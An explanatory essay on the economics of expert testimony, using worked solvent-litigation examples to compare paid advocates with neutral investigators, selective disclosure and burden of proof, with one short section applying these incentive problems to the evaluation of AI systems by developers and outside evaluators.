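# Advocates, Neutral Evaluators and the Incentives of Experts, with Applications to Evaluating AI Systems

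## The problem of relying on interested experts

The economics of expert advice studies decisions that depend on information the *decision-maker*, such as a judge, a regulator or an investor, cannot gather or check herself. She has to rely on experts, who usually have interests of their own. They may be paid by one side, hope for another contract, or gain directly from a particular decision. In the 1970s, economists began to study in earnest how to motivate such experts and how far to believe them, questions that lawyers had already been arguing about for a long time.

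Suppose a worker falls ill after years of handling a solvent and sues the employer. According to Joseph Sanders, a law professor quoted by CancerNetwork, the plaintiff in such a case has to prove that the defendant had a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff damage. The scientific disputes are mostly about causation. The judge must therefore rule on whether the solvent caused the illness, even though she is not a toxicologist. She can hear an expert hired by either side or appoint one herself.

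American courts mostly let the parties choose the experts. *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) cites a sample of Californian civil trials from the mid-1980s, 86 percent of which included expert testimony. Many people dislike this arrangement. Marcia Angell, then executive editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, said that "scientific questions can never be settled by the advocacy process", and Learned Hand, later a famous judge, argued for neutral experts as early as 1901. Federal judges can appoint neutral experts under both the courts' inherent authority and Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts. They seldom do, partly, Kim reports, because they worry about interfering with a contest that the parties are supposed to run.

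Cost also limits the use of neutral experts. In the 1990s two federal judges appointed panels of scientists to help with lawsuits over whether silicone breast implants cause disease. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) describes both. The Oregon panel served about 70 cases, took roughly four months and cost about $76,000. The national panel served about 27,000 cases, took three years and cost about $1 million, plus more than $1 million for lawyers to represent the experts themselves. Both panels' reports agreed with what independent panels later found, but Hooper and colleagues still advise judges to appoint such panels only in extraordinary cases, because of the cost, the delay and the difficulty of finding qualified people who will serve. Spread over 27,000 cases, the national panel cost about $75 a case, but a lone worker with a solvent claim would have no other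 plaintiffs to share the cost with.

### Getting the work done and getting the truth told

Suppose the judge appoints a toxicologist anyway. He has to reconstruct the worker's exposure, run tests and read the epidemiology, which is tedious and expensive. The judge faces two separate problems: getting him to do this work (the *effort problem*) and getting him to tell her what he found (the *reporting problem*).

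Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives the economists' names for these two problems. *Moral hazard* is the difficulty of getting people to exert effort that others cannot easily monitor, and *adverse selection* is the difficulty of getting them to share private information honestly. *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001), a widely used textbook by Laffont and Martimort, uses the plainer labels "hidden action" and "hidden knowledge". Laffont and Martimort also point out that neither problem arises from conflicting interests alone. If the toxicologist had different interests from the judge but no private information, the judge could write a contract that dictated everything he did.

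An expert may have good reason to be honest but little reason to investigate thoroughly, or the reverse. A salaried government toxicologist with no stake in a lawsuit has no reason to lie, but also little reason to put extra work into studying exposure records. The plaintiff's expert has a strong incentive to look for evidence of causation, but none to mention a test that points against it. Kim's model of litigation centres on this trade-off. Over some range of costs, the parties will consult an expert when an impartial judge would not, but for the same amount of expert advice, the judge decides more accurately if she consults the experts herself.

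Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, argues that legal scholars have concentrated on how officials use information and tended to neglect how they acquire it. Often the same crude policy tool has to govern both, and a rule that makes the best use of existing evidence may leave nobody with a reason to collect more.

### What the expert gets paid for

An *information-based reward* pays the expert for each piece of evidence he produces. A *decision-based reward* depends on the judge's decision, regardless of the evidence behind it. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) calls these direct and indirect rewards. Its example of a decision-based reward is the pay of a plaintiff's lawyer, which depends on whether the case succeeds and how large the damages are, not on the quality of the argument. Tirole thinks decision-based rewards are common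 because it is hard to write a contract that describes in advance the information one would like someone to find. Even experts who bill by the hour are partly rewarded for the decision if law firms prefer to rehire the witnesses who helped them win.

An *advocate* is someone who is rewarded if the judge reaches a particular decision, whether or not it is correct. A *neutral investigator* has no assigned cause and looks for evidence on all sides. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) gives the standard formal argument that two opposed advocates can serve the judge better than a neutral investigator, even though the neutral investigator seems the obvious choice.

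Rewards also differ in strength. Incentives are *high-powered* when the expert's pay varies a lot with some measured result, and *low-powered* when it varies little or not at all, as with a salary or a flat fee. A flat fee removes the temptation to slant the report, but it also removes the reason to put effort into it, so it is hard to decide how strong the incentives should be.

Even when a judge can pay an expert directly for evidence, she may have to pay him more than his effort costs him. Laffont and Martimort's basic model shows why. As a made-up example, suppose the full investigation costs the toxicologist $10,000 in time. If he does it, he has a 60 percent chance of a usable result. If he skips it, he still has a 20 percent chance, because he may find something in the published literature. The judge sees only whether he brings a result. Investigating raises his chance by 40 percentage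 points, so the bonus for a result must be at least $10,000 / 0.4 = $25,000 to make the work worthwhile for him. With that bonus, he expects to earn 60 percent of $25,000, or $15,000, for work that costs him $10,000. The extra $5,000 is his *rent*, the expected pay above what he needs to cover his effort.

In principle, the court could avoid paying this rent by paying the expert $20,000 for a result and fining him $5,000 for coming back with nothing. The difference in pay between success and failure would still be $25,000, so he would still work, and his expected pay would fall to exactly $10,000. But few experts would sign such a contract, and many could not pay the fine. Economists call a floor on pay *limited liability*; in the simplest version, used here, pay cannot be negative. Limited liability and unobserved effort together create the rent.

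In general, if the work costs *c* and the chance of a result is *a* with work and *b* without it, then the smallest sufficient bonus is *c*/(*a* − *b*) and the rent is *bc*/(*a* − *b*). The rent is zero when an expert who does no work has no chance of a result, and it grows quickly as *b* approaches *a*. It also distorts what the court asks for. If the better chance of a result is worth $12,000 to the court, an investigation that costs the expert $10,000 is worth doing, but the court would decline to pay $15,000 for it.

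### How far a report should move a belief

When a judge receives an expert's report, how much she should rely on it depends first on whether she can check it. *Hard evidence* is information that an expert can hide but cannot forge, because the decision-maker can verify it once she sees it, such as a laboratory result with its samples and records. *Soft information* is a claim the decision-maker cannot check, such as "in my professional judgment the solvent did it".

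The judge can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how much to change her mind. The set-up here is Kim's, and the figures are illustrative. Before hearing anyone, the judge thinks the solvent is as likely as not to have caused the illness. An expert who investigates gets a usable result 60 percent of the time, and a usable result is right 80 percent of the time. In 100 such cases, she should expect the following.

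| | Solvent caused the illness (50 cases) | Solvent did not (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Result for causation | 24 | 6 |
| Result against causation | 6 | 24 |
| No usable result | 20 | 20 |

If she sees a result for causation, she is in one of the 30 cases in the top row. The solvent was the cause in 24 of those, so her belief that it was the cause should rise from 50 to 80 percent.

The same calculation works for any starting belief if she uses odds. A result for causation is four times as likely when the solvent is to blame (24 in 50) as when it is not (6 in 50). This factor of four is the *likelihood ratio*, and she multiplies her prior odds by it. If she had started at 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7, she would end at 12 to 7, or about 63 percent. One result for causation and one against leave her odds unchanged, because the first multiplies them by four and the second divides them by four.

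If her own appointee reports that he found nothing usable, the case is in the bottom row and her belief stays at 50 percent. If instead only the plaintiff has consulted an expert, and the plaintiff shows her nothing, her belief should fall. The plaintiff would show nothing in all the bottom-row cases and would also withhold any result against causation. Together these include 26 cases in which the solvent was to blame and 44 in which it was not, so her belief that it was to blame should be 26/70, about 37 percent. If she rules for whichever side is more probably right, the plaintiff loses. In Kim's terms, the plaintiff carries the *burden of proof*, which here means only that the plaintiff loses when nobody shows any evidence.

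The judge should therefore react differently to the same report, or the same silence, depending on the incentives of the person it comes from. *Credibility* is how far a report should move a listener who understands those incentives. Soft information from an advocate is the extreme case. An expert who gains only if the plaintiff wins, and whose word nobody can check, will blame the solvent in all 100 cases, so hearing him do so leaves the judge's estimate at 50 percent.

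Hard evidence can also lose most of its value if the judge cannot see how the party selected it. Kim quotes the legal scholar Samuel Gross, who explains that American procedure allows a party to consult a dozen experts informally, retain the five most promising, and then name as a witness the one with the most favourable opinion. The other side generally cannot find out about the rest. Suppose the plaintiff consults twelve experts of the kind in the table, each with an independent chance of a result, and presents one who found for causation. The plaintiff can nearly always find such an expert when the claim is true, but can also find one about 78 percent of the time when it is false. A judge who knew this, and who initially gave the claim a 50 percent chance of being true, should raise that to only about 56 percent, even though the result she sees is genuine. In practice she does not know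 whether the plaintiff consulted one expert or twelve.

### Rules fixed in advance

So far the judge has taken the experts' behaviour as given and interpreted it as well as she can. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that instead studies which rules, announced beforehand, would lead self-interested people to give a decision-maker what she needs. As *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) explains, Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule specified in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Participants may withhold information or send false information if it suits them. Often they may also refuse to take part, so the rules must leave them no worse off than if they stayed away (the *participation constraint*).

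The Independent Institute gives the example of two children who share a pie fairly if one cuts and the other chooses. Rules are *incentive compatible* when each participant does best by being honest and following them, provided the others do the same. The *revelation principle*, one of the field's main results, is that incentive-compatible rules can produce any outcome that self-interested people would reach under other rules. Checking only incentive-compatible rules is therefore enough to find out whether a goal is attainable.

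Getting honest reports from interested parties usually requires giving something up, as an example of Myerson's shows. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, a potential buyer values it at either $100 or $20, and each possibility is equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the midpoint. This rule gives the seller a reason to lie, even though it seems fair. If he values the object at $0 and admits it, he sells at $10 or $50, for an average gain of $30. If he claims $80 instead, he sells only to a buyer who values it at $100, but at $90, for an average gain of $45.

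Myerson fixes this by making anyone who claims to be reluctant risk losing the sale. When only one side reports being keen to trade, the mediator lets the sale go ahead with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the keen side a gain of $20. The seller now expects $33.33 whether he lies or not, so honesty is an equilibrium. However, one time in twelve the mediator blocks a sale that both people wanted.

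This assumes that the mediator will stick to her rule, but she has a good reason to break it when both parties have told her the truth and the rule forbids a sale that would benefit them both. If they expect her to relent, though, the seller makes $35 on average by telling the truth and $40 by lying, so the seller will lie.

A judge has the same trouble when she wants to encourage effort. Suppose she announces that she will reject any claim of causation without a full exposure study, and the plaintiff brings a cheaper study that makes causation more likely than not. If nothing binds her to the announcement, a judge who cares about getting this case right will rule for the plaintiff, and the next plaintiff will not pay for a full study either. This is Stephenson's conflict between using information well and getting people to acquire it. A decision-maker who cannot commit will do whatever looks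 best given what she has seen, and the experts plan around that. In Kim's model, for instance, the burden of proof falls on whichever side the judge's beliefs go against when both stay silent, rather than being set by a rule she lays down. One way out is to give the decision to someone with harsher preferences, which is how Tirole explains why a finance ministry takes control of a public enterprise that has overspent.

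### The same structure in evaluating AI

Someone deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release or buy is in much the same position as the judge. The developer knows most about the system, has a financial stake in the decision, and often supplies the evidence. A test that outsiders can rerun is hard evidence, but the developer may have run many other tests without disclosing them. An assurance that internal testing found nothing worrying is soft information. The effort problem returns when outside evaluators assess AI companies, and when one AI system checks another's work. With outside evaluators, there is also the question of who pays them.

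## Why two opposed advocates can outperform one neutral investigator

Suppose a regulator sets the legal limit on workers' exposure to the solvent. She can tighten the limit, relax it or leave it alone. A study might find illness among workers exposed at the current limit, which would favour tightening it. Cost figures might show that a looser limit would save factories money and harm nobody, which would favour relaxing it. She should tighten the limit if she sees only the study and relax it if she sees only the figures. If she sees neither, or sees both and they cancel out, she should leave it alone.

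Apart from the solvent, this is the model that Tirole sketched in 1993 and developed with Dewatripont in *Advocates*. The three decisions are usually labelled A, B and the status quo. An expert who investigates one cause gives up *K*, mostly in time, and finds evidence for that cause with probability *x*. An expert who does not investigate finds nothing. The regulator cannot see whether an expert has investigated, his pay cannot be negative, and the decision matters enough that she wants both causes investigated. For now, experts show her everything they find.

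The most important assumption is that all rewards are decision-based, meaning they depend only on what the regulator decides. The regulator can tell good evidence from bad. But in the version of the model restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), she could not prove to a court what an expert had delivered, whereas anyone can verify whether the limit changed.

### One investigator

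Suppose the regulator hires one neutral investigator to look into both causes. She pays him *w* if the limit changes in either direction and nothing if it stays the same, because paying him for the status quo would only make him more inclined to do nothing. He has three options.

| What he investigates | Chance that the limit changes | Expected pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
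| One cause | *x* | *xw* − *K* |
| Both causes | 2*x*(1 − *x*) | 2*x*(1 − *x*)*w* − 2*K* |

The last row shows the chance that exactly one of the two searches succeeds. If both succeed, the findings cancel out, the limit stays where it is, and he earns nothing, just as if he had not searched.

Suppose he has decided to look for evidence of harm and is considering whether to look into the costs as well. The second search earns him the wage if it succeeds and the first fails, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*), but loses him the wage if both succeed, which has probability *x*². It therefore raises his chance of being rewarded by *x*(1 − 2*x*), so he will do it only if *w* is at least *K*/(*x*(1 − 2*x*)).

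When *x* reaches 1/2, the extra search is as likely to lose him the wage as to win it, so no wage will persuade him to search both sides. Fines would not help either, because his choice depends on the gap between his pay when the limit changes and his pay when it doesn't. Paying more for one direction than for the other would also not help, because he would have more to lose by investigating the less rewarding side.

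If *x* = 0.3 and *K* = 1, the wage must be at least 1/(0.3 × 0.4), or 8.33. When the investigator searches both sides, the limit changes 42 percent of the time, so the regulator expects to pay him 3.5 for work that costs him 2, leaving him a rent of 1.5. He earns this rent because he could do half the job, whereas the toxicologist in the earlier example earned one because he might have got a result without working. If the investigator looked into only one cause, he would expect to earn 0.3 × 8.33 − 1, which is also 1.5, so the wage must leave him at least that much when he looks into both.

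If the regulator wanted only the health evidence, she could pay him 3.33 for a tighter limit and nothing otherwise, at an expected cost of 1. Having him investigate the other cause too therefore adds 2.5 to her expected cost, although the work costs only 1. If the extra evidence is worth 2 to her, she will not pay for it.

This calculation assumes that the investigator must commit to both searches in advance. If he can see his health results before starting on the costs, he has no reason to continue once he has found evidence of harm, since more work can only lose him the reward. No decision-based wage will then make him investigate fully, however small *x* is.

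### Two advocates

Now suppose the regulator hires two experts. One earns a wage only if the regulator tightens the limit, and the other only if she relaxes it. The advocate for tightening wins if he finds evidence and his opponent does not, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*) if both search. If he does not search, he cannot win. A wage of *K*/(*x*(1 − *x*)) is therefore enough to make him search. If he suspected that his opponent was not searching, he would have even more reason to search, since he would be more likely to win.

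With the same numbers, each advocate needs a wage of 1/(0.3 × 0.7), or 4.76. Each collects it 21 percent of the time, so each costs the regulator 1 on average, and the two together cost 2. Neither earns any rent, and the regulator gets the same evidence that the neutral investigator would have given her for 3.5.

The two causes conflict as much as before. An advocate's finding is still worthless to him if his opponent also finds something, so he needs 4.76 rather than 3.33. But he cannot control what his opponent finds, whereas the neutral investigator can avoid the conflict by not looking.

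The table gives the smallest sufficient wages for other values of *x*, again with *K* = 1.

| Chance of finding evidence (*x*) | Wage for one investigator | His expected cost | Wage for each advocate | Expected cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.50 | 2.25 | 11.11 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 8.33 | 2.67 | 6.25 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 8.33 | 3.50 | 4.76 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 12.50 | 6.00 | 4.17 | 2 |
| 0.5 | none works | – | 4.00 | 2 |
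| 0.6 | none works | – | 4.17 | 2 |

When evidence is hard to find, conflicting findings are rare, so a neutral investigator costs only slightly more than two advocates. The case for advocates is strongest when a competent search on either side would probably find evidence, which is plausible for a well-studied chemical and less so for a new one.

### Paying for the evidence instead

The advocates would lose their advantage if the regulator could write a contract that paid for evidence. She could offer a single investigator *K*/*x* for each finding, or 3.33 in the example. Each search would earn him 1 on average, regardless of the other search's result. He would investigate both causes at a total cost of 2 and earn no rent, even if *x* were above 1/2. Tirole makes this point himself.

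The strength of the argument depends on how closely experts' rewards follow the decision in practice. Tirole admits to overstating how closely they do. People close to a decision often remember whether an official made a good case, and a good case may help his career even if he lost. A toxicologist whose colleagues admire a thorough but inconclusive report already has something like an information-based reward, so he faces a milder conflict between the two searches than the model implies.

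The regulator may also have a reason to use advocates when it can pay for evidence. In *Partisan Advocates*, Kim (2014) allows contracts to depend on the information an expert provides as well as on the decision. He finds that partisan experts cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they argue against each other, and that the decision-maker prefers opposed partisans to the other arrangements he considers. Put simply, people work for less when they care about the result. If an advocate in the example would value a tighter limit at 1 for its own sake, a wage of 3.76 would motivate him as well as 4.76 motivates someone who cares only about money. Dewatripont and Tirole's experts are of the second kind, and become advocates because of how the regulator pays them.

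Paying for each finding also gets harder when the expert already has a hunch. *Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) studies a buyer who can pay one expert for hard evidence. The expert has a private hunch about the right answer, and he chooses which side to investigate and how hard. If the buyer pays equally for evidence on both sides, he looks for evidence that supports his hunch, since he is more likely to find it. The buyer would often prefer him to look for evidence against it, which is more likely to change the decision.

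When searching is cheap, this doesn't matter much. A small reward makes the expert search so thoroughly that if he doesn't find what he expected, the buyer can conclude that he was probably wrong. In Zou's model, equal rewards for evidence on either side are best as long as a full-effort search costs less than about 5 percent of what a wrong decision costs the buyer. Above that, the buyer should pay for evidence on one side only, even though she has no preference between the two. At the switching point, the reward rises from 0.161 to 0.185 (as a share of the loss from a wrong decision), but the chance of having to pay it falls from 73 to 45 percent. Her expected payment therefore drops from about 0.12 to 0.08, though her decisions become less accurate. So even a buyer who can pay directly for evidence may end up with an expert who has a reason to search on only one side, and nobody searching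 on the other.

### How well the result holds up

There is laboratory evidence for the basic incentive problem. Hoppe and Kusterer (2011), in *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*, tested a closely related model in which effort on one task makes success on another less likely. Both tasks received effort significantly less often when one person was responsible for both than when two people had one each. *Job Design with Conflicting Tasks Reconsidered* (Schmitz, 2012) reports that the experiment had 474 subjects and that the workers were salespeople who could promote one or two products. The tasks conflicted when the products were substitutes, so that selling one made it harder to sell the other. When there was no conflict, the employer did better with a single salesperson, as the theory predicts. None of the subjects had to look for evidence, so the experiment supports the claim about conflicting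 tasks in general but is only a weak test of the claim about experts.

The finding that advocates earn no rent is more fragile. Beniers and colleagues divide the time for research into two periods and let evidence turn up in either. If the advocate for tightening the limit finds something early, the best his opponent can do is find evidence of his own and restore the status quo. That earns him nothing, so he stops working. To keep him working, the regulator has to pay him when the status quo is kept too, and then he can sometimes be paid without having done any work.

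This can be expensive. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that evidence for a given cause exists, and that a search finds existing evidence 60 percent of the time, which gives *x* = 0.3 in the first period as before. By Beniers and colleagues' formula, each advocate then earns a rent of about 4.1, on top of an expected 1.7 for his effort. Having the advocates search one after the other reduces these rents, but makes the decision slower or the search less complete. The neutral investigator, if his pay depended on the decision, would stop as soon as he found something, so he would not be a cheaper way to get the full search.

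Timing can even reverse the result if pay depends on something other than the decision. Schmitz considers two successive tasks, where success in the first makes effort in the second less effective. The employer can see whether each task succeeded and pay accordingly. Suppose effort costs 1 per task and an idle worker succeeds 20 percent of the time. Effort adds 40 percentage points to the chance of success, but only 20 points in the second task if the first succeeded. Schmitz's formulas give an expected wage bill of 3.0 if one worker does both tasks and 3.3 if two workers do one each. After a first success, the employer has to pay generously for success in the second task, because effort there raises the chance of success less. If the same worker does both tasks, the prospect of that pay also motivates him to succeed in the first.

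Dewatripont and Tirole's regulator can pay only for decisions, so she could not write Schmitz's contract. But other employers can, and for them a conflict between two tasks does not by itself justify giving the tasks to different people.

The model also assumes that the two advocates have equally strong incentives to investigate. The regulator can arrange this if she pays them herself, but in many disputes each side pays for its own case. Suppose that *x* = 0.3 and *K* = 1, as before, and that winning is worth 10 to the factories and 4 to the workers' representatives. If the factories did not investigate, the representatives would, since they would expect to gain 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for an effort of 1. But the factories will investigate whether or not the representatives do. That lowers the representatives' expected gain to 0.21 × 4 = 0.84, so they don't investigate, and the regulator hears only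 from the factories.

Kusterer finds the same pattern in a chapter of his doctoral thesis, where he models a firm and a public agency arguing over a proposal with several aspects. The agency's staff earn fixed wages and gain less from winning than the firm's consultants and lawyers do. As a result, the firm may search for evidence on every aspect while the agency searches on none. Kusterer suggests making fewer aspects relevant to the decision so that the weaker side can keep up.

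### What goes wrong when experts hide findings

So far the experts have shown the regulator everything. If they can hide evidence, both arrangements lead to mistakes, but of different kinds.

A neutral investigator who has found evidence on both sides will want to hide one of the findings, because he earns the wage only if the limit changes, and showing both leaves it unchanged. Tirole describes him as wanting to show that he has been busy and got things moving. Because he hides evidence, the regulator changes the limit too often. In the example, both searches succeed 9 percent of the time, and each time she makes a change that the full evidence does not support.

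Being able to hide evidence also makes the investigator easier to motivate, because the extra search can never lose him the reward if he can always drop an inconvenient finding. A wage of *K*/(*x*(1 − *x*)) is then enough, the same as an advocate's, and it works even when *x* is above 1/2. With *x* = 0.3, he costs the regulator 2.43 on average instead of 3.5. With *x* = 0.6, no wage would make an investigator who shows everything search both sides, but a wage of 4.17 is enough for one who may hide findings. However, both searches then succeed in 36 percent of cases, and each of those cases ends in an unjustified change. A regulator who understood this would trust a one-sided report less, and might not act on it at all.

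An advocate has no reason to hide evidence for his own cause, but while looking for it he may find evidence for the other side. Tirole's examples are an environment ministry that discovers how costly it is to curb pollution, and an energy ministry that discovers that nuclear power will be expensive. Neither ministry wants to publicise what it found. If the opposing advocate has missed the same evidence, the regulator sees nothing and keeps the status quo when she should have changed it. Advocates therefore produce too little change, unlike a neutral investigator, who produces too much.

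Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. Beniers and colleagues call the loss from wrongly keeping the status quo *inertia* and the loss from wrongly backing one cause *extremism*. If the solvent is slowly poisoning people, inertia may be the greater danger, and the advocates' habit of hiding unwelcome findings is a serious drawback. If changing the limit means rebuilding factories, the regulator may worry more about a neutral investigator who wants to appear hardworking.

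### Advocates as a check on the decision-maker

So far we have assumed that the regulator is honest. Dewatripont and Tirole argue that advocates are also useful if she might abuse her position. A neutral investigator whose pay depends on the decision has no reason to object to a baseless change, because he earns his wage when the limit changes in either direction. With an advocate on each side, one of them has a reason to appeal if the regulator wrongly favours the other's cause. The wages in the basic model don't quite guarantee this, because an advocate earns nothing whether his side loses or the status quo stands. To appeal merely to restore the status quo, he would need some further stake, such as a client who would be grateful for it.

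*Decision Rules and Information Provision* (Iossa and Palumbo, 2002) examines when this kind of check is worth having. In its model, one of two parties to a dispute is in the right. The decision-maker knows which, but she may be biased and gain from ruling the wrong way. Hard evidence comes either from an investigator with no stake, who searches twice and reports honestly, or from the parties, who search once each and hide anything that hurts them. The losing party can pay to appeal. An appeal uncovers any evidence that somebody hid the first time, but no new evidence.

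Suppose each search has a 60 percent chance of proving who is right. The investigator searches twice and finds nothing in 16 percent of cases. When the parties search instead, only the one in the right will show what it finds, so the decision-maker sees no evidence in 40 percent of cases. If a fixed rule requires her to keep the status quo when nobody shows evidence, her bias can do no harm, if she has any, and the investigator is better because he leaves fewer cases unresolved.

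If the decision-maker has wide discretion, the comparison can go the other way. When an honest investigator finds nothing, a biased decision-maker can safely rule the wrong way, since both parties know that an appeal would find nothing either. When the parties investigate instead, she has to worry about what they are hiding. In 60 percent of the cases where neither shows her anything, the party in the wrong is hiding evidence that would expose her on appeal.

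Suppose that half of all decision-makers are biased, that an appeal costs a party a tenth of what winning is worth, and that being overturned hurts a biased decision-maker as much as a wrongful ruling benefits her. With the investigator, biased decision-makers rule wrongly in 8 percent of all cases. With the parties in charge, Iossa and Palumbo's formulas imply that a biased decision-maker takes only about 15 percent of her opportunities to rule wrongly, so wrongful rulings fall to 3 percent of cases before any appeals succeed. But if being overturned hurt her less than two-thirds as much as a wrongful ruling benefits her, she would take every opportunity, and wrongful rulings would rise to 20 percent of cases before appeals.

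The parties also have an advantage over an investigator who hides evidence just as often as they do. Each party knows what its opponent would want to hide, so it can better judge when an appeal is worth making. Iossa and Palumbo find that punishing parties for hiding evidence would be a mistake as long as appeals are cheap enough to work as a check, because parties pay for appeals in the hope of uncovering hidden evidence.

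They see the same pattern in actual institutions. Civil-law countries tie judges more closely to predetermined standards and have an impartial investigator gather evidence, while common-law countries give judges more discretion and rely on the parties to gather it. European and American antitrust law differ in a similar way. These systems differ in many other respects, so the match is only weak evidence for the theory.

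## What advocates disclose and what they withhold

Advocates withhold findings that hurt their side, but a decision-maker who expects this can still learn from what they leave out. How much she learns depends mainly on whether she knows they have something to hide.

Suppose the solvent's manufacturer has a test report that gives the probability that the solvent is harmless. The regulator knows the report exists and can verify it once she sees it. Before seeing it, she thinks every figure from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, so her estimate is 50 percent. The manufacturer wants to raise that estimate as far as it can. It can withhold the report but cannot alter it.

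If the regulator ignored the manufacturer's silence and kept her estimate at 50 percent, the manufacturer would show any figure above 50 and withhold the rest. She should therefore assume that a withheld figure is below 50, and 25 on average. But then a manufacturer with a figure of 40 does better to show it. Once every figure above 25 is disclosed, the withheld figures average 12.5, and so on until only the worst possible report stays hidden. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this *unravelling* argument around 1980. Where it holds, the regulator learns everything from one biased party and doesn't need to hear from an opponent.

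Unravelling stops early if the regulator can't tell whether the manufacturer has a report, because a manufacturer with bad results can then pretend to have none. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, credit this version of the model to Dye and Shin. If there is a 60 percent chance that a report exists, the manufacturer withholds any figure below about 39. Out of 100 such manufacturers, 40 have no report and about 23 are hiding one, and the hidden figures average 19. The average across all the silent manufacturers is about 39, so a manufacturer with exactly that figure gains nothing by showing it.

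In general, the manufacturer withholds figures below *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the square root of the chance that no report exists. This threshold is 24 percent when the regulator is 90 percent sure that a report exists, and still 9 percent when she is 99 percent sure. Withholding also hurts manufacturers that have no report. With a 60 percent chance of a report, the regulator's estimate for them falls from 50 to 39 percent.

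A cost of disclosure also stops the unravelling, even if she is certain that the report exists. If showing the report costs the manufacturer the equivalent of 10 points in her estimate, it will withhold any figure below 20. The withheld figures average 10, so she estimates 10 when it shows nothing. A manufacturer with a figure of 20 does equally well by showing it, since 20 minus the cost of 10 is also 10.

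### What an opponent adds

Unravelling also requires a regulator who reasons about motives and knows what evidence to expect. If she has never heard of tests for liver damage, she won't notice that nobody has mentioned one. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, show that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can make up for this.

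Suppose the manufacturer and a trade union both have the results of the same 20 animal tests, 12 of which found no harm and 8 of which found tumours. The manufacturer shows the regulator the 12 and the union shows her the 8. Because any result that hurts one party helps the other, she sees all 20 without having to consider why either party disclosed what it did.

This assumes that both parties have all the results, can prove them, and can show them at little or no cost. It also assumes that the regulator can interpret the results and that the parties disagree about every piece of evidence that matters. If the manufacturer and the union both want to keep a factory open, neither will show her the study that would lead her to close it. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough when the listener is unsophisticated or badly informed. In some settings she needs both competing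 parties and a good deal of scepticism.

The result also weakens if each party might not have the evidence. In the example of the single test report, the manufacturer and the union might each have a 60 percent chance of holding a copy, independently of each other. If both are silent, the regulator has no more reason to suspect one than the other, so her estimate stays at 50. The manufacturer therefore withholds any figure below 50, whereas on its own it would have shown everything above 39. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) prove in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that whenever two opposed parties may hold the same evidence and disclosure is free, each discloses less than it would alone. The regulator is still better off here with both parties than with the manufacturer alone, because the union shows her the low figures that the manufacturer hides.

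### Making use of silence

A decision-maker can learn more from two parties' silence when one is better informed than the other. Shin (1998) finds in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* that hearing two opposed parties is strictly better than having the arbitrator investigate, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from choosing which party bears the burden of proof.

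In a simplified example, an employer has a 90 percent chance of finding conclusive evidence about the solvent, and a worker has a 30 percent chance. An arbitrator who investigates for herself has a 60 percent chance, the average of the two. Each side is equally likely to be right.

If the arbitrator investigates, she finds nothing in 40 of 100 cases and has to guess, so she gets 20 wrong. If she leaves the investigation to the parties, only the party that is right will show her what it finds. Neither party shows her anything in 5 of the 50 cases where the employer is right and 35 of the 50 where the worker is right. She should therefore rule for the worker in these cases, which puts the burden of proof on the employer and reduces her errors to 5.

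This depends on her knowing which side is better informed. If she put the burden on the worker by mistake, she would get 35 cases wrong. In this simplified version, the advantage also disappears when both parties have a 60 percent chance, because she learns nothing from their silence and again gets 20 wrong.

The working-paper version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997) adds that improving an interested party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's does not. In the example, with the worker's chance fixed at 60 percent, raising the employer's from 30 to 60 percent prevents no mistakes, but raising it from 60 to 90 percent prevents 15 in every 100 cases. Either increase in the arbitrator's chance would prevent 15.

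### Who should hire the experts?

Shin's comparison takes the parties' information as given, but in court somebody has to pay for it. Kim asks whether the parties or the judge should pay. The figures from the solvent case can illustrate his answer. Each side is equally likely to be right, an expert gets a usable result 60 percent of the time, and 80 percent of those results are correct.

With these figures, if only the plaintiff has consulted an expert and he shows the judge nothing, the judge is about 63 percent sure that the solvent is harmless, and the plaintiff loses. He cannot win without an expert, so he has a strong reason to hire one. In 100 cases, an expert would find for causation 30 times, correctly in 24 and wrongly in 6, and the plaintiff would win all 30. A judge who would otherwise rule for the employer would get 24 more cases right by hiring the same expert but 6 others wrong,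 for a net gain of 18 correct rulings. If winning is worth $100,000 to a party and a correct ruling is worth the same to the court, the plaintiff will pay up to $30,000 for an expert and the court only $18,000.

The employer wins when the evidence is balanced, so he hires an expert only to cancel out the plaintiff's. This works in about 6 in 100 cases, and he will therefore pay up to $5,760 for one. Kim's formulas give the following results when each party can hire one expert and the court can hire two.

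| Cost of an expert | Experts hired by the parties | Wrong rulings | Experts hired by the court | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $30,000 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| $18,000 to $30,000 | 1 | 32% | 0 | 50% |
| $7,200 to $18,000 | 1 | 32% | 1 | 32% |
| $5,760 to $7,200 | 1 | 32% | 2 | 25% |
| Below $5,760 | 2 | 32% | 2 | 25% |

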